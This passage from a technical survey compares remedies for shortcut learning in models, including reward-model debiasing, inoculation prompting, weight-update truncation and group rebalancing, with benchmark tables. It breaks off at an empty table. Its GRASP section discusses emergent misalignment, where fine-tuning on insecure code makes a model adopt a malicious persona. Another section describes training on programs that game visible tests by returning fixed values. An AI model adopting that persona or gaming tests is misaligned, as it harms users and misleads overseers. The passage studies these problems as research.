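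- Δr is the difference in scores between the preferred answer and the other one.
- Φ_j is the value of shortcut j, such as length.
- α_j is the weight of shortcut j, and the weights sum to one.
- ω_j sets how far apart two values must be to count as different.
- λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of the two corrections.

K is close to 1 when the two answers have similar shortcut features, such as length and tone, and close to 0 when these features differ a lot. The reward model must therefore separate the answers' scores by a wider margin when their shortcut features are similar. The second correction penalises any correlation between scores and shortcut features across a batch.

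The first correction is weak in practice because Ye and colleagues never set λ₁ above 0.1. For a pair with equal scores, it raises the gradient from 0.5 to at most 0.525. The correlation penalty probably accounts for more of the method's effect.

On RM-Bench, PRISM's scores barely correlated with length, tone or flattery, while an ordinary reward model's scores correlated strongly with length. PRISM's accuracy was 71.0%, compared with 70.1% for the best of the other reward models listed, which had different training data. On RewardBench, PRISM scored 87.8% and the best competing remedy with the same base model scored 87.0%. The design is questionable in one respect, because GPT-4o's ratings include helpfulness, which a reward model ought to track. Penalising the correlation between helpfulness and the reward score could stop the model from learning part of its task.

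### Changing the preference pairs

The alternative is to change the data by adding or removing preference pairs. Zhao and colleagues describe RRM (2025) as data augmentation that uses a causal framework to balance the preference data. As a simple example of balancing, suppose people preferred the longer answer in 580 of 1,000 pairs. Adding 160 pairs in which the shorter answer is better would remove the correlation with length.

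Balanced data may not be enough, though. In the pairs from Li and colleagues' length experiment, the preferred answers were already about 84 tokens shorter on average, yet the ordinary reward model still scored longer answers higher. The preference for length may have come from pretraining or from a subtler pattern in the pairs.

In Ye and colleagues' experiments, language models trained with PRISM had higher win rates than those trained with RRM. RRM also scored lower than PRISM on RewardBench, at 84.2%, but it used a different base model, so the RewardBench scores are not directly comparable.

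Li and colleagues tested filtering on a shortcut they had planted. They added about 2% more pairs to a set of 71,600 preference pairs. The two answers in each added pair were identical except that one used bold type or a list, and the label always favoured the formatted version. An ordinary reward model trained on this data preferred bold text in 89.0% of test pairs and lists in 92.5%. Filtering out the biased pairs reduced these figures to 49.0% and 52.5%, and the information-theoretic method reduced them to 51.2% and 52.0%, all close to the ideal of 50%.

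Filtering lowered all four RewardBench scores, by 3.7 to 7.6 points. The information-theoretic method lowered one score by 5.3 points and raised the other three by 6.5 to 8.7. Li and colleagues conclude that removing biased pairs harms the reward model's ability to learn. This harm is hard to explain if the filter removed only the planted pairs, which contained no information about quality. Some of the difference may come from variation between training runs.

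### Asking for the shortcut during training

Fine-tuning a language model on example answers raises a similar problem, because the examples may demonstrate an unwanted behaviour along with the desired skill. Two papers from October 2025 propose the same remedy, inoculation prompting. The developer edits the training prompts to request the unwanted behaviour, fine-tunes as usual, and leaves the request out at test time.

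Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, tested this on a shortcut in restaurant reviews. They trained Llama 3 8B Instruct to rate each review's sentiment from 0 to 4, using a prompt that also listed the topics the review mentioned. In the training data, reviews that mentioned ambiance were always rated 3 or 4, and all others were rated 0, 1 or 2. The test data reversed this pattern, so a model that relied on it would do badly. One of the inoculation prompts was "Reviews with the ambiance category have higher sentiment than other reviews."

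Over at least ten runs, the best inoculation prompt recovered most of the accuracy lost to the shortcut. Even the worst of the six prompts did substantially better than ordinary training followed by a corrective instruction at test time. Prompts that made the same statement about food or shoe size did much worse, so the content of the prompt mattered. The method also worked when food was the shortcut and the prompt did not list the topics. Inoculation did not significantly reduce accuracy on data without the shortcut.

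Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in a second paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, showed that the effect can be selective. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers to maths questions written in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinary fine-tuning taught it both habits. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the model afterwards answered other questions in English but still often used capitals. They suggest that the instruction makes the Spanish unsurprising, so there is less pressure during training to change the model's general behaviour.

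Wichers and colleagues express a similar idea in a formula. Let T measure how strongly a model shows the unwanted behaviour:

T_after = T_before + k (T_data − T_prompted)

- T_before and T_after are the levels without the instruction, before and after fine-tuning.
- T_data is the level in the training answers.
- T_prompted is the level that the instruction produces before fine-tuning.
- k is the share of the change that carries over when the instruction is absent.

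Suppose the model starts at 10, the data show 90, the instruction alone produces 80 and k = 1. Inoculated training then raises the level only to 20, while ordinary training would raise it to 90. The formula implies that the instruction that produces the most unwanted behaviour before training works best. Across the prompts for restaurant reviews, the correlation between how much unwanted behaviour a prompt produced before training and how well it worked as an inoculation was 0.90. In three other experiments, it was between 0.57 and 0.69.

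The formula also explains why Wichers and colleagues failed to teach GPT-4.1 mini empathy without playfulness. Asking for playful answers during training prevented the model from learning either trait. Playful answers tend to be empathetic too, so the instruction already produced much of the empathy that training was meant to teach.

### How far the prompt resembles a biased model

Inoculation prompting is data-centric by Ravichander and colleagues' definition, since the developer edits the inputs and then trains normally. But it can also be understood as a product of experts in which the prompted model serves as the biased model. The instruction already accounts for what the shortcut predicts, so the remaining error does little to teach the model the shortcut. After training, the developer removes the instruction, much as one discards the biased model.

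The comparison is inexact, partly because a biased model usually has its own parameters, often frozen, whereas the response to the instruction depends on the same parameters that training is changing. Preliminary results in two of Wichers and colleagues' four settings suggest that inoculation protects less when training runs longer, perhaps because training overrides the model's initial interpretation of the instruction.

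An inoculation prompt can also work when it doesn't elicit the shortcut before training. In one experiment, the training data consisted of programs that passed a visible test by returning a fixed value. None of the prompts made the Qwen 2 base model write such programs before training, but training with the prompts still reduced this behavior. A biased model that could not predict the shortcut would not have reduced it.

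The two methods also differ in the training data they need. The restaurant data had no examples that conflicted with the shortcut, so a product of experts with an accurate biased model would have given the main model no gradient for separating high ratings from low ones. Inoculation worked anyway, presumably because the model had learned something about sentiment in pretraining and could interpret the instruction. Inoculation may therefore help where reweighting and ensembles cannot, provided someone can describe the shortcut in words.

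Removing the instruction leaves the shortcut in the model. When Wichers and colleagues told the inoculated Llama model to use ambiance, it relied on the shortcut more than an ordinarily trained model did. Tan and colleagues found that other instructions could also bring back an inoculated habit, and that a little of it sometimes appeared without any instruction.

### Truncating the weight update

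Sun and Troitskii (2026), in *Shortcuts in the Tail*, correct a model after fine-tuning. For each weight matrix, they subtract the original weights from the fine-tuned ones and decompose the difference into simple patterns:

ΔW = Σ_i σ_i u_i v_iᵀ

In this singular value decomposition, each pattern responds to one direction in the layer's input (v_i) and changes one direction in its output (u_i), with strength σ_i. The method keeps only the strongest patterns and adds them to the original weights, with no further training.

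They tested three models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on CivilComments, MNLI, FEVER and QQP, and measured the gap in accuracy between majority and minority groups. Keeping 5% to 20% of the patterns narrowed the gap in all 12 combinations of model and dataset, while accuracy fell by less than two points. The reductions in the gap ranged from 23% for Gemma 3 1B on MNLI to 68% for Qwen2.5 0.5B on CivilComments. The abstract reports up to a fivefold reduction on CivilComments, but a 68% reduction is about threefold.

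The order of the patterns matters. On CivilComments, keeping only the weakest patterns reduced accuracy faster than it reduced the gap, and keeping random ones gave results in between. Sun and Troitskii also tried LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that uses fewer computing resources and restricts the update to a few patterns from the start. Its results were close to those of ordinary fine-tuning, so a small update is not enough by itself.

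They suggest that fine-tuning stores broad task knowledge in the strong patterns and less consistent regularities, including shortcuts, in the weak ones. However, they did not examine the patterns directly, and some of the improvement may come from moving the model back towards its original weights. This was clearly the case when they fine-tuned a model on film reviews after adding a marker to every negative review and to no positive one. Its accuracy on a balanced test was then about 51%, and truncation raised it towards the original model's 87% only by undoing the fine-tuning.

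The method requires no group labels to compute, but choosing how many patterns to keep does require them. Sun and Troitskii report the setting that reduces the gap most, and measuring the gap requires group labels. Just Train Twice also needs group labels in a similar way, though this is not obvious.

### Blocking the strongest direction

GRASP, from Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, starts from nearly the opposite assumption, that the strongest pattern is the shortcut. It has three steps:

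1. Fine-tune the model with LoRA in the ordinary way.
2. For each matrix that LoRA updates, find the strongest pattern in the update, u vᵀ. Then discard the update.
3. Fine-tune again from the original model. At each step, remove from the gradient g the part that lies along that pattern:

g ← g − ⟨g, u vᵀ⟩ u vᵀ

Here ⟨g, u vᵀ⟩ measures how much of the gradient lies along the pattern. The projection stops fine-tuning from adding to the pattern but keeps what the pretrained model already stored there, which the model may need for the task.

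The method assumes that the shortcut pushes the weights in the same direction on every example, while a complex task spreads its effect over many directions. It also assumes that the shortcut surprises the pretrained model and so produces large gradients. Under these assumptions, the match between the strongest pattern and the shortcut, on a scale from 0 to 1, is at least

1 − 2m / (a√r)

minus a noise term that shrinks as the dataset grows. Here a is the average strength of the shortcut's gradient, m is that of the task's, and r is the number of directions over which the task spreads. If the shortcut is four times as strong as the task and r = 16, the match is at least 0.875 before noise. If they are equally strong and r = 4, the bound is zero and guarantees nothing.

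The main tests concern emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model give harmful answers on unrelated topics. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues treat the malicious persona behind the code as the shortcut. GRASP removed all the misalignment they measured in a 32-billion-parameter coding model and kept 98% of the fine-tuned model's task performance. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on bad medical advice, it reduced misalignment about fivefold. In a model fine-tuned on financial advice from right-leaning Reddit users, it more than halved the resulting political drift on other topics and improved the financial advice.

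Inoculation can address the same problem. Tan and colleagues found that adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts greatly reduced emergent misalignment on three datasets, while the models still learned the narrow tasks. With GRASP, nobody has to describe the persona beforehand, but the method requires a second fine-tuning run.

The shortcut can plausibly lie in the strongest patterns of one update and the weakest of another because the training data differ. The persona is present in every example of insecure code, so its effect accumulates in one strong pattern. In CivilComments or MNLI, the shortcut fails on some examples, and the task may dominate the update. The type of fine-tuning also differs. Sun and Troitskii updated all the weights and found no removable tail in LoRA updates. A developer therefore has to find out what the strongest patterns do before removing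 either the strongest or the weakest. On CivilComments, removing the strongest patterns destroyed task accuracy.

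## Direct comparisons and the conditions under which each family helps

Researchers rarely compare remedies from both families on equal terms. According to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, people who use different names for the problem often work in isolation, and their methods make slightly different assumptions about the data and the shortcut. The most controlled comparison uses shortcuts that researchers planted deliberately.

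### Two planted shortcuts, one of them targeted

Ravichander and colleagues asked what a model learns instead when a remedy steers it away from a shortcut. Nobody can list every shortcut in a real dataset, so in 2023 they built six two-class tasks. Three use pairs of ten-number sequences:

- Greater number: is the first number of sequence 1 larger than the first number of sequence 2?
- Number sum: do the first five numbers of sequence 1 have the larger sum?
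- Factorisation: is the sum of the first five numbers in either sequence divisible by 7, 11 or 13?

The other three use pairs of sentences:

- Lexical inference: are the words that differ synonyms, such as "sickness" and "illness", or antonyms?
- Logical inference: given a list of people walking down a street, is a long statement with "and" and "or" about them true?
- Commonsense inference: in "The sniper shot the terrorist because he had orders", does "he" mean the sniper?

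Each task has two shortcuts. One is a single token that correlates with a label. In the lexical task, for example, "hate" becomes "like" in some entailed pairs and "love" in some non-entailed pairs. The other is an overlap between the two inputs, such as an added phrase that matches in entailed pairs and differs in non-entailed pairs.

They trained BERT with reweighting, the product of experts and confidence regularisation, all aimed at the token shortcut. To measure reliance on a shortcut, they counted how often the model's prediction matched the label associated with the shortcut. A score of 0.5 means no reliance, and 1 means every prediction follows the shortcut. The table gives averages over five runs.

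| Task | Overlap reliance: ordinary | Reweighting | Product | Confidence reg. | Accuracy without shortcuts: ordinary | Reweighting | Product | Confidence reg. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greater number | 0.534 | 0.590 | 0.603 | 0.587 | 94.5 | 94.0 | 94.0 | 85.5 |
| Number sum | 0.606 | 0.904 | 0.627 | 0.563 | 83.0 | 80.1 | 80.8 | 76.8 |
| Factorisation | 0.687 | 0.995 | 0.992 | 0.760 | 49.9 | 49.9 | 50.0 | 49.9 |
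| Lexical | 0.750 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.825 | 67.6 | 67.1 | 70.1 | 66.6 |
| Logical | 0.637 | 0.904 | 0.746 | 0.627 | 100.0 | 99.7 | 93.8 | 99.1 |
| Commonsense | 0.727 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.652 | 50.2 | 51.1 | 50.6 | 49.8 |

Reweighting and the product of experts both reduced reliance on the token from between 0.85 and 0.99 to about 0.5 on every task, so a researcher who tested only for the token would have reported a success. But reliance on the overlap rose on every task with both methods. Ravichander and colleagues describe the rise as consistent, although confidence regularisation lowered overlap reliance on three of the six tasks. The largest gain in accuracy on inputs without shortcuts was only 2.5 points, from the product of experts on the lexical task.

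They then repeated the experiment with the token as the only shortcut, so the model had no other shortcut to switch to. On the greater-number task, reweighting and the product of experts now raised accuracy on inputs without the shortcut from 86.7% to about 95%. On factorisation and commonsense inference, every model stayed between 49% and 53%, close to chance. On the other three tasks, every remedy lowered accuracy, by up to 15 points.

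Ravichander and colleagues conclude that removing shortcuts helps only when the model can learn the task. Whether it can learn depends on the model and the amount of data as well as the task. The commonsense training set had only 2,080 pairs, while RoBERTa-large did well on a similar pronoun test after training on 40,000 WinoGrande sentences. The switch between shortcuts is less specific to BERT, since DeBERTa-large, a newer and larger model, behaved much like BERT on the three sentence tasks.

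### Several shortcuts in images

Image classifiers have the same problem. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, named it after the arcade game in which hitting one mole makes another pop up. They built UrbanCars, a set of images that each show a car, a background and a second object. The task is to tell urban cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. In the training set, the background and the object each independently match the car's type 95% of the time, so both match in 90.25% of images, only one in 9.5%, and neither in 0.25%.

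Worst-group accuracy on such data usually reflects only the 0.25% of images in which both the background and the co-occurring object are unusual, so it can improve while accuracy on another group gets worse. Li and colleagues instead measure how far accuracy falls when the background is unusual, when the co-occurring object is unusual, and when both are. They report that existing remedies often reduce reliance on one shortcut but increase reliance on another.

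They also found a shortcut in ImageNet that nobody had planted: many training pictures of cartons contain a watermark in Chinese characters. Adding a similar watermark to every test image lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.1% to 49.4%, partly because the network mistook other objects for cartons. Training on images with altered textures, a data-centric remedy for reliance on texture, had mixed effects. It reduced the overall drop from 26.7 to 17.3 points, but accuracy without the watermark was only 60.1%. The watermark also raised accuracy on real cartons by 52 points instead of 40, so the network had apparently learned a stronger link between watermarks and cartons.

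Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, derives when removing one shortcut makes some groups worse. In a simplified linear model, each feature pushes the prediction with a strength of log(ρ/(1 − ρ)), where ρ is how often the feature is right in training. The model classifies a group correctly if

s_task + Σ s_aligned − Σ s_conflicting > 0

where the sums cover the shortcuts that the remedy has not removed. Suppose the task feature is right 92% of the time, the background 95% and a watermark 90%. Their strengths are 2.44, 2.94 and 2.20. The table shows what happens to two groups of images when a remedy removes the watermark shortcut.

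| Group | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Background conflicts, watermark aligned | 2.44 − 2.94 + 2.20 = 1.70, correct | 2.44 − 2.94 = −0.50, wrong |
| Both conflict | 2.44 − 2.94 − 2.20 = −2.70, wrong | 2.44 − 2.94 = −0.50, wrong |

The first group loses the accidental benefit of the watermark. Predictions for the worst group move closer to the correct answer, and in this model, removing another shortcut can never lower that group's accuracy.

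The example also suggests that some of the rise in overlap reliance in the planted-shortcut results may come from removing the token's influence, without any change in how strongly the model weighs the overlap. Ravichander and colleagues average over inputs with and without the token. Before the remedy, the token determined the model's prediction on most inputs that contained it, regardless of the overlap.

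Alavi tested the rule on a version of Waterbirds with a watermark as a second shortcut. Editing the training images to break the link between bird type and background lowered accuracy on images with a conflicting watermark from 97.3% to 93.5%. Breaking the link between bird type and watermark instead lowered accuracy on images with a conflicting background from 91.9% to 86.2%. Worst-group accuracy rose from 66.5% to 93.4% with the background edit, 85.8% with the watermark edit and 98.2% with both.

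Methods that infer the shortcut from a weak model can fail when the data contains several shortcuts. In the 2025 paper that introduced MiMu, Zhao and colleagues gave each class in a nine-class image dataset its own watermark, in addition to its usual backgrounds. They tested ViT-Large, a large image model, with random backgrounds, random watermarks or both. Learning from Failure and Just Train Twice changed its accuracy by at most 0.6 points on any test. One likely reason is that few training images conflicted with the watermark, so the first model made few errors that these methods could use. MiMu masks random positions in the model's attention so that the model cannot concentrate on one region, and aligns the remaining attention with that of a calibrated first model. It raised accuracy by 3.1 points with random backgrounds, 6.8 with random watermarks and 4.5 with both.

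### Edited images against group labels

Alavi also compares the two families on the same images. The data-centric method edits training images to randomise a shortcut, for example by replacing the background. GroupDRO, Just Train Twice and last-layer retraining (DFR) use group labels, either in training or for tuning. The table gives worst-group accuracy for ResNet-50.

| Training | Waterbirds | Waterbirds with watermark | UrbanCars | CelebA |
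|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.1 | 66.5 | 20.0 | 44.8 |
| Just Train Twice | 80.6 | 83.1 | 71.2 | 49.8 |
| GroupDRO | 86.3 | 85.6 | 80.5 | 87.6 |
| DFR | 92.2 | 89.6 | 86.9 | 89.9 |
| Exact edits | 94.0 | 98.2 | 94.1 | – |
| Automatically generated edits | 80.0 | 78.9 | 72.0 | 42.8 |

Exact edits gave the best results wherever they were possible. This was on datasets whose makers had assembled each picture from separate parts, so a program could swap one part and leave the rest unchanged. When an image generator edited ordinary pictures, the results were worse than those of GroupDRO and DFR on all four datasets. The generator rarely damaged the object, but only 14% to 43% of the accepted edits changed the type of background.

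Edits that damage the object do more harm. With edits meant to change only the background, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds with a watermark fell from 93.4% to 63.4% when 5% of the accepted edits replaced the bird with one of the other class and kept the old label. Editing both the background and the watermark made training more tolerant of such errors.

Edits have the clearest advantage when the training set has no examples that conflict with the shortcuts and could be reweighted. In another test, Alavi added four shortcuts to 8,000 pictures of cats and dogs, and each shortcut matched the correct label 95% of the time. The expected number of pictures in which all four point to the wrong label is 8,000 × 0.05⁴ = 0.05, so the set probably contains none. Worst-group accuracy was 0.2% with Just Train Twice, 34.4% with GroupDRO, 43.6% with DFR and 71.3% with edits.

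The gains were smaller for text. Training on MNLI with all 12 kinds of rewrite that Alavi tried raised HANS accuracy from 59.0% to 64.7%. Choosing rewrites by how strongly they affected the model gave 62.4%, so broad coverage helped more than this kind of selection.

### Frequency, dataset size and wrong labels

Ravichander and colleagues also varied the training data in their lexical task and compared four methods. The fourth, filtering, removed every example that contained the targeted shortcut, which is simpler than filtering with AFLite or a data map.

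- Frequency: filtering lost the most accuracy as the shortcut became more common, because fewer examples remained. The full training set has 2,808 pairs, so a shortcut in 80% of them would leave about 560.
- Size: reweighting and the product of experts got better at ignoring the targeted shortcut as the dataset grew. Filtering prevented reliance on it at every size, since the model never saw it.
- Wrong labels: as the share of wrong labels grew, ordinary training and confidence regularisation relied more on the targeted shortcut. The other three methods relied more on the untargeted one, and filtering did so most.

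In a comparison on one artificial task, reweighting and the product of experts often behaved alike. Confidence regularisation did worse than the other methods in many settings and was sometimes little better than ordinary training. However, it had the best balance of scores on MNLI in *Mind the Trade-off*, so its ranking depends on the data. Even the artificial task's full training set is 140 times smaller than MNLI.

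A harsher filter lowers accuracy on MNLI itself. Korakakis and colleagues removed every entailed pair with high word overlap and every contradiction with a negation in the hypothesis. BERT-base trained normally on the remaining data scored 58.9% on MNLI and 54.3% on HANS, compared with 84.9% and 62.4% when trained on the full data. Training with their own method, InterpoLated Learning, on the same reduced data gave 65.3% and 71.9%. As in He and colleagues' failed deletion experiment of 2019, removing the examples that fit the shortcut reverses it.

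The evidence on wrong labels is weaker. When Korakakis and colleagues changed 5% of MNLI's training labels, the accuracy of BERT-base with ordinary training fell from 84.9% to 41.8%. Four earlier remedies scored between 35% and 38%, and InterpoLated Learning scored 64.8%. This ranking fits the concern that many remedies give mislabelled examples extra weight. But mislabelling 5% of the examples seems far too little to halve the accuracy of ordinary training, so something else may have gone wrong.

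### Ten remedies on BERT-base

The broadest comparison on the language tasks also comes from Korakakis and colleagues, who in 2025 trained BERT-base with their own method and nine earlier ones. The out-of-distribution tests are HANS for MNLI, the symmetric test for FEVER, and PAWS for QQP. All accuracies are averages over five runs.

| Training | HANS | Symmetric FEVER | PAWS | Average, out of distribution | Average, in distribution | Hours on MNLI |
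|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.4 | 55.9 | 33.8 | 50.7 | 87.8 | 4 |
| GroupDRO | 72.5 | 64.1 | 52.9 | 63.2 | 87.1 | – |
| Product of experts | 69.7 | 61.9 | 51.3 | 61.0 | 86.5 | 6 |
| Confidence regularisation | 71.9 | 62.4 | 52.7 | 62.3 | 87.2 | 7 |
| Just Train Twice | 71.8 | 62.3 | 52.5 | 62.2 | 86.8 | 8 |
| DFR | 72.3 | 62.7 | 53.5 | 62.8 | 87.0 | 4 |
| Minimax | 72.4 | 62.6 | 53.8 | 62.9 | 85.6 | 5 |
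| Product with a weak model | 71.8 | 62.1 | 53.2 | 62.4 | 85.9 | 6 |
| Correct-N-Contrast | 72.4 | 62.8 | 53.5 | 62.9 | 85.6 | 39 |
| RNF | 69.9 | 61.4 | 52.2 | 61.2 | 85.4 | 5 |
| InterpoLated Learning | 75.6 | 68.7 | 56.9 | 67.1 | 87.4 | 5 |

Minimax learns the example weights during training, and RNF (representation neutralisation) tries to neutralise shortcut features in the representation. The nine earlier methods differ greatly in design, but their out-of-distribution averages lie within 2.2 points of each other. Their in-distribution averages vary almost as much. Methods that used prior information about the aligned and conflicting examples averaged 86.5% to 87.2% in distribution, while the four earlier methods without it averaged 85.4% to 85.9%. A user could therefore reasonably choose among the nine by in-distribution accuracy, training time and what they know about the shortcut.

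InterpoLated Learning is clearly ahead, but this comes from the paper that introduced it. The HANS figures also combine both labels.

The table includes no filtering methods and no counterfactual or generated examples, so it isn't enough to rank the two families. In a separate comparison, Korakakis and colleagues tested two augmentation methods that blend training examples. Mixup, which blends random pairs, scored 69.3% on HANS. LISA, which uses group labels to choose the pairs, scored 72.2%, about the same as the better model-centric methods.

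Most of these gains disappeared on tests that were not designed around a known shortcut. The researchers trained BERT-base on six tasks and tested it on data from other sources, for example training on film reviews and testing on product reviews. Ordinary training averaged 69.3%. The three earlier methods gained at most 0.6 points, with Minimax at 69.9%, the product with a weak model at 69.5% and RNF at 69.4%. InterpoLated Learning scored 72.4%.

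### Rebalancing and separating features in medical images

Müller and Berens tested both families, alone and together, in 2026. They used three image datasets in which a second property predicts the label:

- handwritten digits, where the task is to tell 0–4 from 5–9 and the shortcut is the thickness of the line
- chest X-rays, where the task is to detect fluid around the lungs and the shortcut is the patient's sex
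- eye scans, where the task is to detect deposits called drusen and the shortcut is an artificial filter

The shortcut agreed with the label in 95% of training images. The data-centric method, rebalancing, repeats images from the rare combinations of label and shortcut. Most of the model-centric methods split the representation into two parts, z₁ and z₂. The first part predicts the label and the second predicts the shortcut. Training minimises

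L = ½(L₁ + L₂) + λ D(z₁, z₂)

where L₁ and L₂ are the two prediction losses, D measures how strongly the parts depend on each other, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The researchers tried three versions of D. They also tried adversarial training, which keeps a single representation.

The next table shows results on test data in which the correlation was reversed, so a model that follows the shortcut should fail. Each cell lists the scores for digits, X-rays and eye scans, in that order. Scores are AUROC in percent, where 50 is chance.

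| Change to the model | Without rebalancing | With rebalancing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88 / 46 / 74 | 97 / 84 / 90 |
| Adversarial training | 96 / 64 / 93 | 96 / 72 / 92 |
| Splitting, distance correlation | 92 / 49 / 88 | 98 / 85 / 98 |
| Splitting, mutual information | 98 / 85 / 97 | 97 / 84 / 97 |
| Splitting, maximum mean discrepancy | 91 / 49 / 82 | 97 / 77 / 93 |

Rebalancing alone recovered most of the lost performance. Adding the distance-correlation penalty gave the most consistent results, so the paper concludes that the families work best together. But this combination beat rebalancing by only one point on digits and X-rays. It won by eight points on eye scans, where the scores for rebalancing varied by nine points between training folds. Splitting with mutual information worked as well without rebalancing as with it.

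Training times differ more than the scores. Rebalancing took one to six minutes, and rebalancing combined with distance correlation took three to ten. Splitting with mutual information took 52 minutes on X-rays, 76 minutes on eye scans and over eight hours on digits. All of these methods need a shortcut label for every training image. Each experiment had one known shortcut, and Müller and Berens warn that a model may switch to a different one.

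### How strong the shortcut must be

Remedies help most when the shortcut is strong. On the digits, Müller and Berens saw no substantial gain over ordinary training until the shortcut predicted the correct label more than 85% of the time. At 95%, most methods gained 5 to 10 points, and at 98% the best gained 25 to 30. On the eye scans, clear gains began at about 90%. On the X-rays, several methods already helped at 70% to 85%, so the threshold depends on the data.

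Korakakis and colleagues found a similar threshold in text. They added a label to the start of each MNLI hypothesis. In training, the label was correct with probability p and random otherwise, and in the test it was always random. BERT-base gained nothing from InterpoLated Learning when p was 0.2 or 0.4. The method raised accuracy from 60.9% to 73.5% when p was 0.6, and from 55.9% to 72.9% when p was 0.8.

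### Simple balancing

Rebalancing also does well on the standard worst-group benchmarks. In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) compared GroupDRO and Just Train Twice with four simple rebalancing procedures. These procedures either discard examples until all classes or groups are the same size, or sample examples so that each class or group appears equally often. The researchers ran every method five times with each of 50 random combinations of settings.

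The table gives worst-group accuracy for ResNet-50 on the two image datasets and BERT on the two text datasets. The last column gives the average when the researchers chose the settings by average validation accuracy, which needs no group labels.

| Training | CelebA | Waterbirds | MNLI | CivilComments | Average | Average, tuned without group labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.7 | 85.5 | 67.6 | 61.3 | 73.5 | 57.9 |
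| Just Train Twice | 75.6 | 85.6 | 67.5 | 67.8 | 74.1 | 54.4 |
| Equal sampling of classes | 82.9 | 86.1 | 68.0 | 67.5 | 76.2 | 63.1 |
| Discarding to equal classes | 79.9 | 82.4 | 64.9 | 51.2 | 69.6 | 45.2 |
| Equal sampling of groups | 84.3 | 87.6 | 69.6 | 72.0 | 78.4 | 61.2 |
| Discarding to equal groups | 85.6 | 89.1 | 68.9 | 71.8 | 78.8 | 68.4 |
| GroupDRO | 86.9 | 87.1 | 78.0 | 69.9 | 80.5 | 65.6 |

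Discarding examples to equalise the groups came within two points of GroupDRO on average, even though it keeps only 224 of the 4,795 Waterbirds training images. It took 5 minutes per epoch, compared with 39 for GroupDRO. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) proves that discarding can help when the data have heavy tails, meaning extreme examples are fairly common. A large group then tends to contain the most extreme ones, which can shift the boundary between the classes at the expense of small groups.

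GroupDRO won clearly only on MNLI, by 8.4 points. Idrissi and colleagues suggest this is because negation, the shortcut in this version of MNLI, helps with only a small share of the examples. Balancing the groups by discarding examples also removes most of the data there, since the smallest group has 1,521 pairs and six groups of that size retain 9,126 of about 206,000.

When training used no group labels, sampling the classes equally beat Just Train Twice by 2.1 points. The gap was 8.7 points when tuning used no group labels either. Sampling classes equally suits the four benchmarks because their rare groups often belong to rare classes. In CelebA, for instance, only 15% of people are blond, and very few of those are men.

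Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, extended this kind of comparison to 20 algorithms, 12 datasets and more than 10,000 trained models. They found that existing algorithms improve robustness to some kinds of shift between groups but not others. They also found a trade-off between worst-group accuracy and other important measures, so the ranking of methods depends on the measure.

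### Tuning and baselines

Much of a reported gain can come from how the researchers tuned the methods. In the paper that introduced Just Train Twice, the method beat ordinary training by 14 points on Waterbirds and 34 on CelebA. In the comparison by Idrissi and colleagues, it led by 0.1 points on Waterbirds and trailed by 4 on CelebA. Its Waterbirds score changed little between the two papers (86.7% and 85.6%), but the score for ordinary training rose from 72.6% to 85.5%. This is probably because Idrissi and colleagues also chose the learning rate, regularisation, batch size and stopping point for ordinary training based on worst-group accuracy.

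This also means that group labels may matter more for tuning than for training. Every method in the last table lost 10 to 24 points when the researchers tuned it by average accuracy. Choosing settings by worst-class accuracy is a partial solution. It requires no group labels, and Yang and colleagues found that it works surprisingly well. It is less clear that this would help on balanced data such as MNLI, where every class includes both common and rare groups.

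Clark and colleagues tuned directly on the out-of-distribution test for VQA-CP, and Ghaddar and colleagues did so for all their tasks. This makes results look even better, but the gains show what the methods can achieve when the user already has examples of the shift, which is easier than preparing for an unknown one.

Comparing a copied score with a different baseline can turn a gain into a loss. In the MiMu paper, Zhao and colleagues took their results for earlier methods from another paper but trained their own ordinary BERT. Confidence regularisation scores 19.8% on the non-duplicates in PAWS in both the MiMu paper and *Mind the Trade-off* (2020). This is a gain of 10 points over the ordinary model in *Mind the Trade-off*, which scored 9.8%, but a loss of 3.4 points against the one in the MiMu paper, which scored 23.2%.

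### Variation between runs

Small differences on HANS are unreliable unless each method is run many times. Xiong and colleagues reported a standard deviation of 3.4 points over five runs for the product of experts. If two methods both vary that much and each is run five times, the standard error of the difference between their averages is 3.4 × √(2/5) ≈ 2.2 points. A gap of less than about 4 points could easily be due to chance, and many published leads on HANS are smaller than that.

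The standard deviations on HANS in the ten-method comparison are lower, between 0.5 and 1.8 points. The lead of InterpoLated Learning is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but seven of the nine earlier methods are within 0.7 points of each other, so their ranking is not meaningful.

### The base model

A better base model can help more than a remedy. In Du and colleagues' figures, ordinary RoBERTa-base scored higher on HANS than the early BERT-base models with remedies. In the 2025 experiments by Korakakis and colleagues, ordinary BERT-large scored 73.8% on HANS, higher than BERT-base with any of the nine earlier methods.

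This does not hold for every shortcut. On PAWS, ordinary BERT-large scored 42.9% and T5-3B, with 3 billion parameters, scored 51.2%, both below the 51.3% to 53.8% that BERT-base reached with the earlier remedies. InterpoLated Learning still helped the larger model, raising T5-3B from 78.9% to 84.5% on HANS and from 51.2% to 65.1% on PAWS.

Pretraining on more data does not guarantee robustness either. Li and colleagues tested CLIP, an image model that learns from captions, without training it on ImageNet. The watermark still raised CLIP's accuracy on cartons by 12 to 16 points, probably because the hundreds of millions of web images in CLIP's training data also include watermarked cartons.

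Adding data can also help less as the base model improves, as happened with Wu and colleagues' generated examples. A comparison between families is therefore informative only if both start from the same model, and the result may not hold for a newer one.

### Conditions and what they favour

The table lists the remedy best supported by the evidence for each common condition. Evidence counts as strong when several independent experiments agree, moderate when there are few experiments or they share a narrow setting, and weak when the results are doubtful or inconsistent.

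| Condition | What it favours | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
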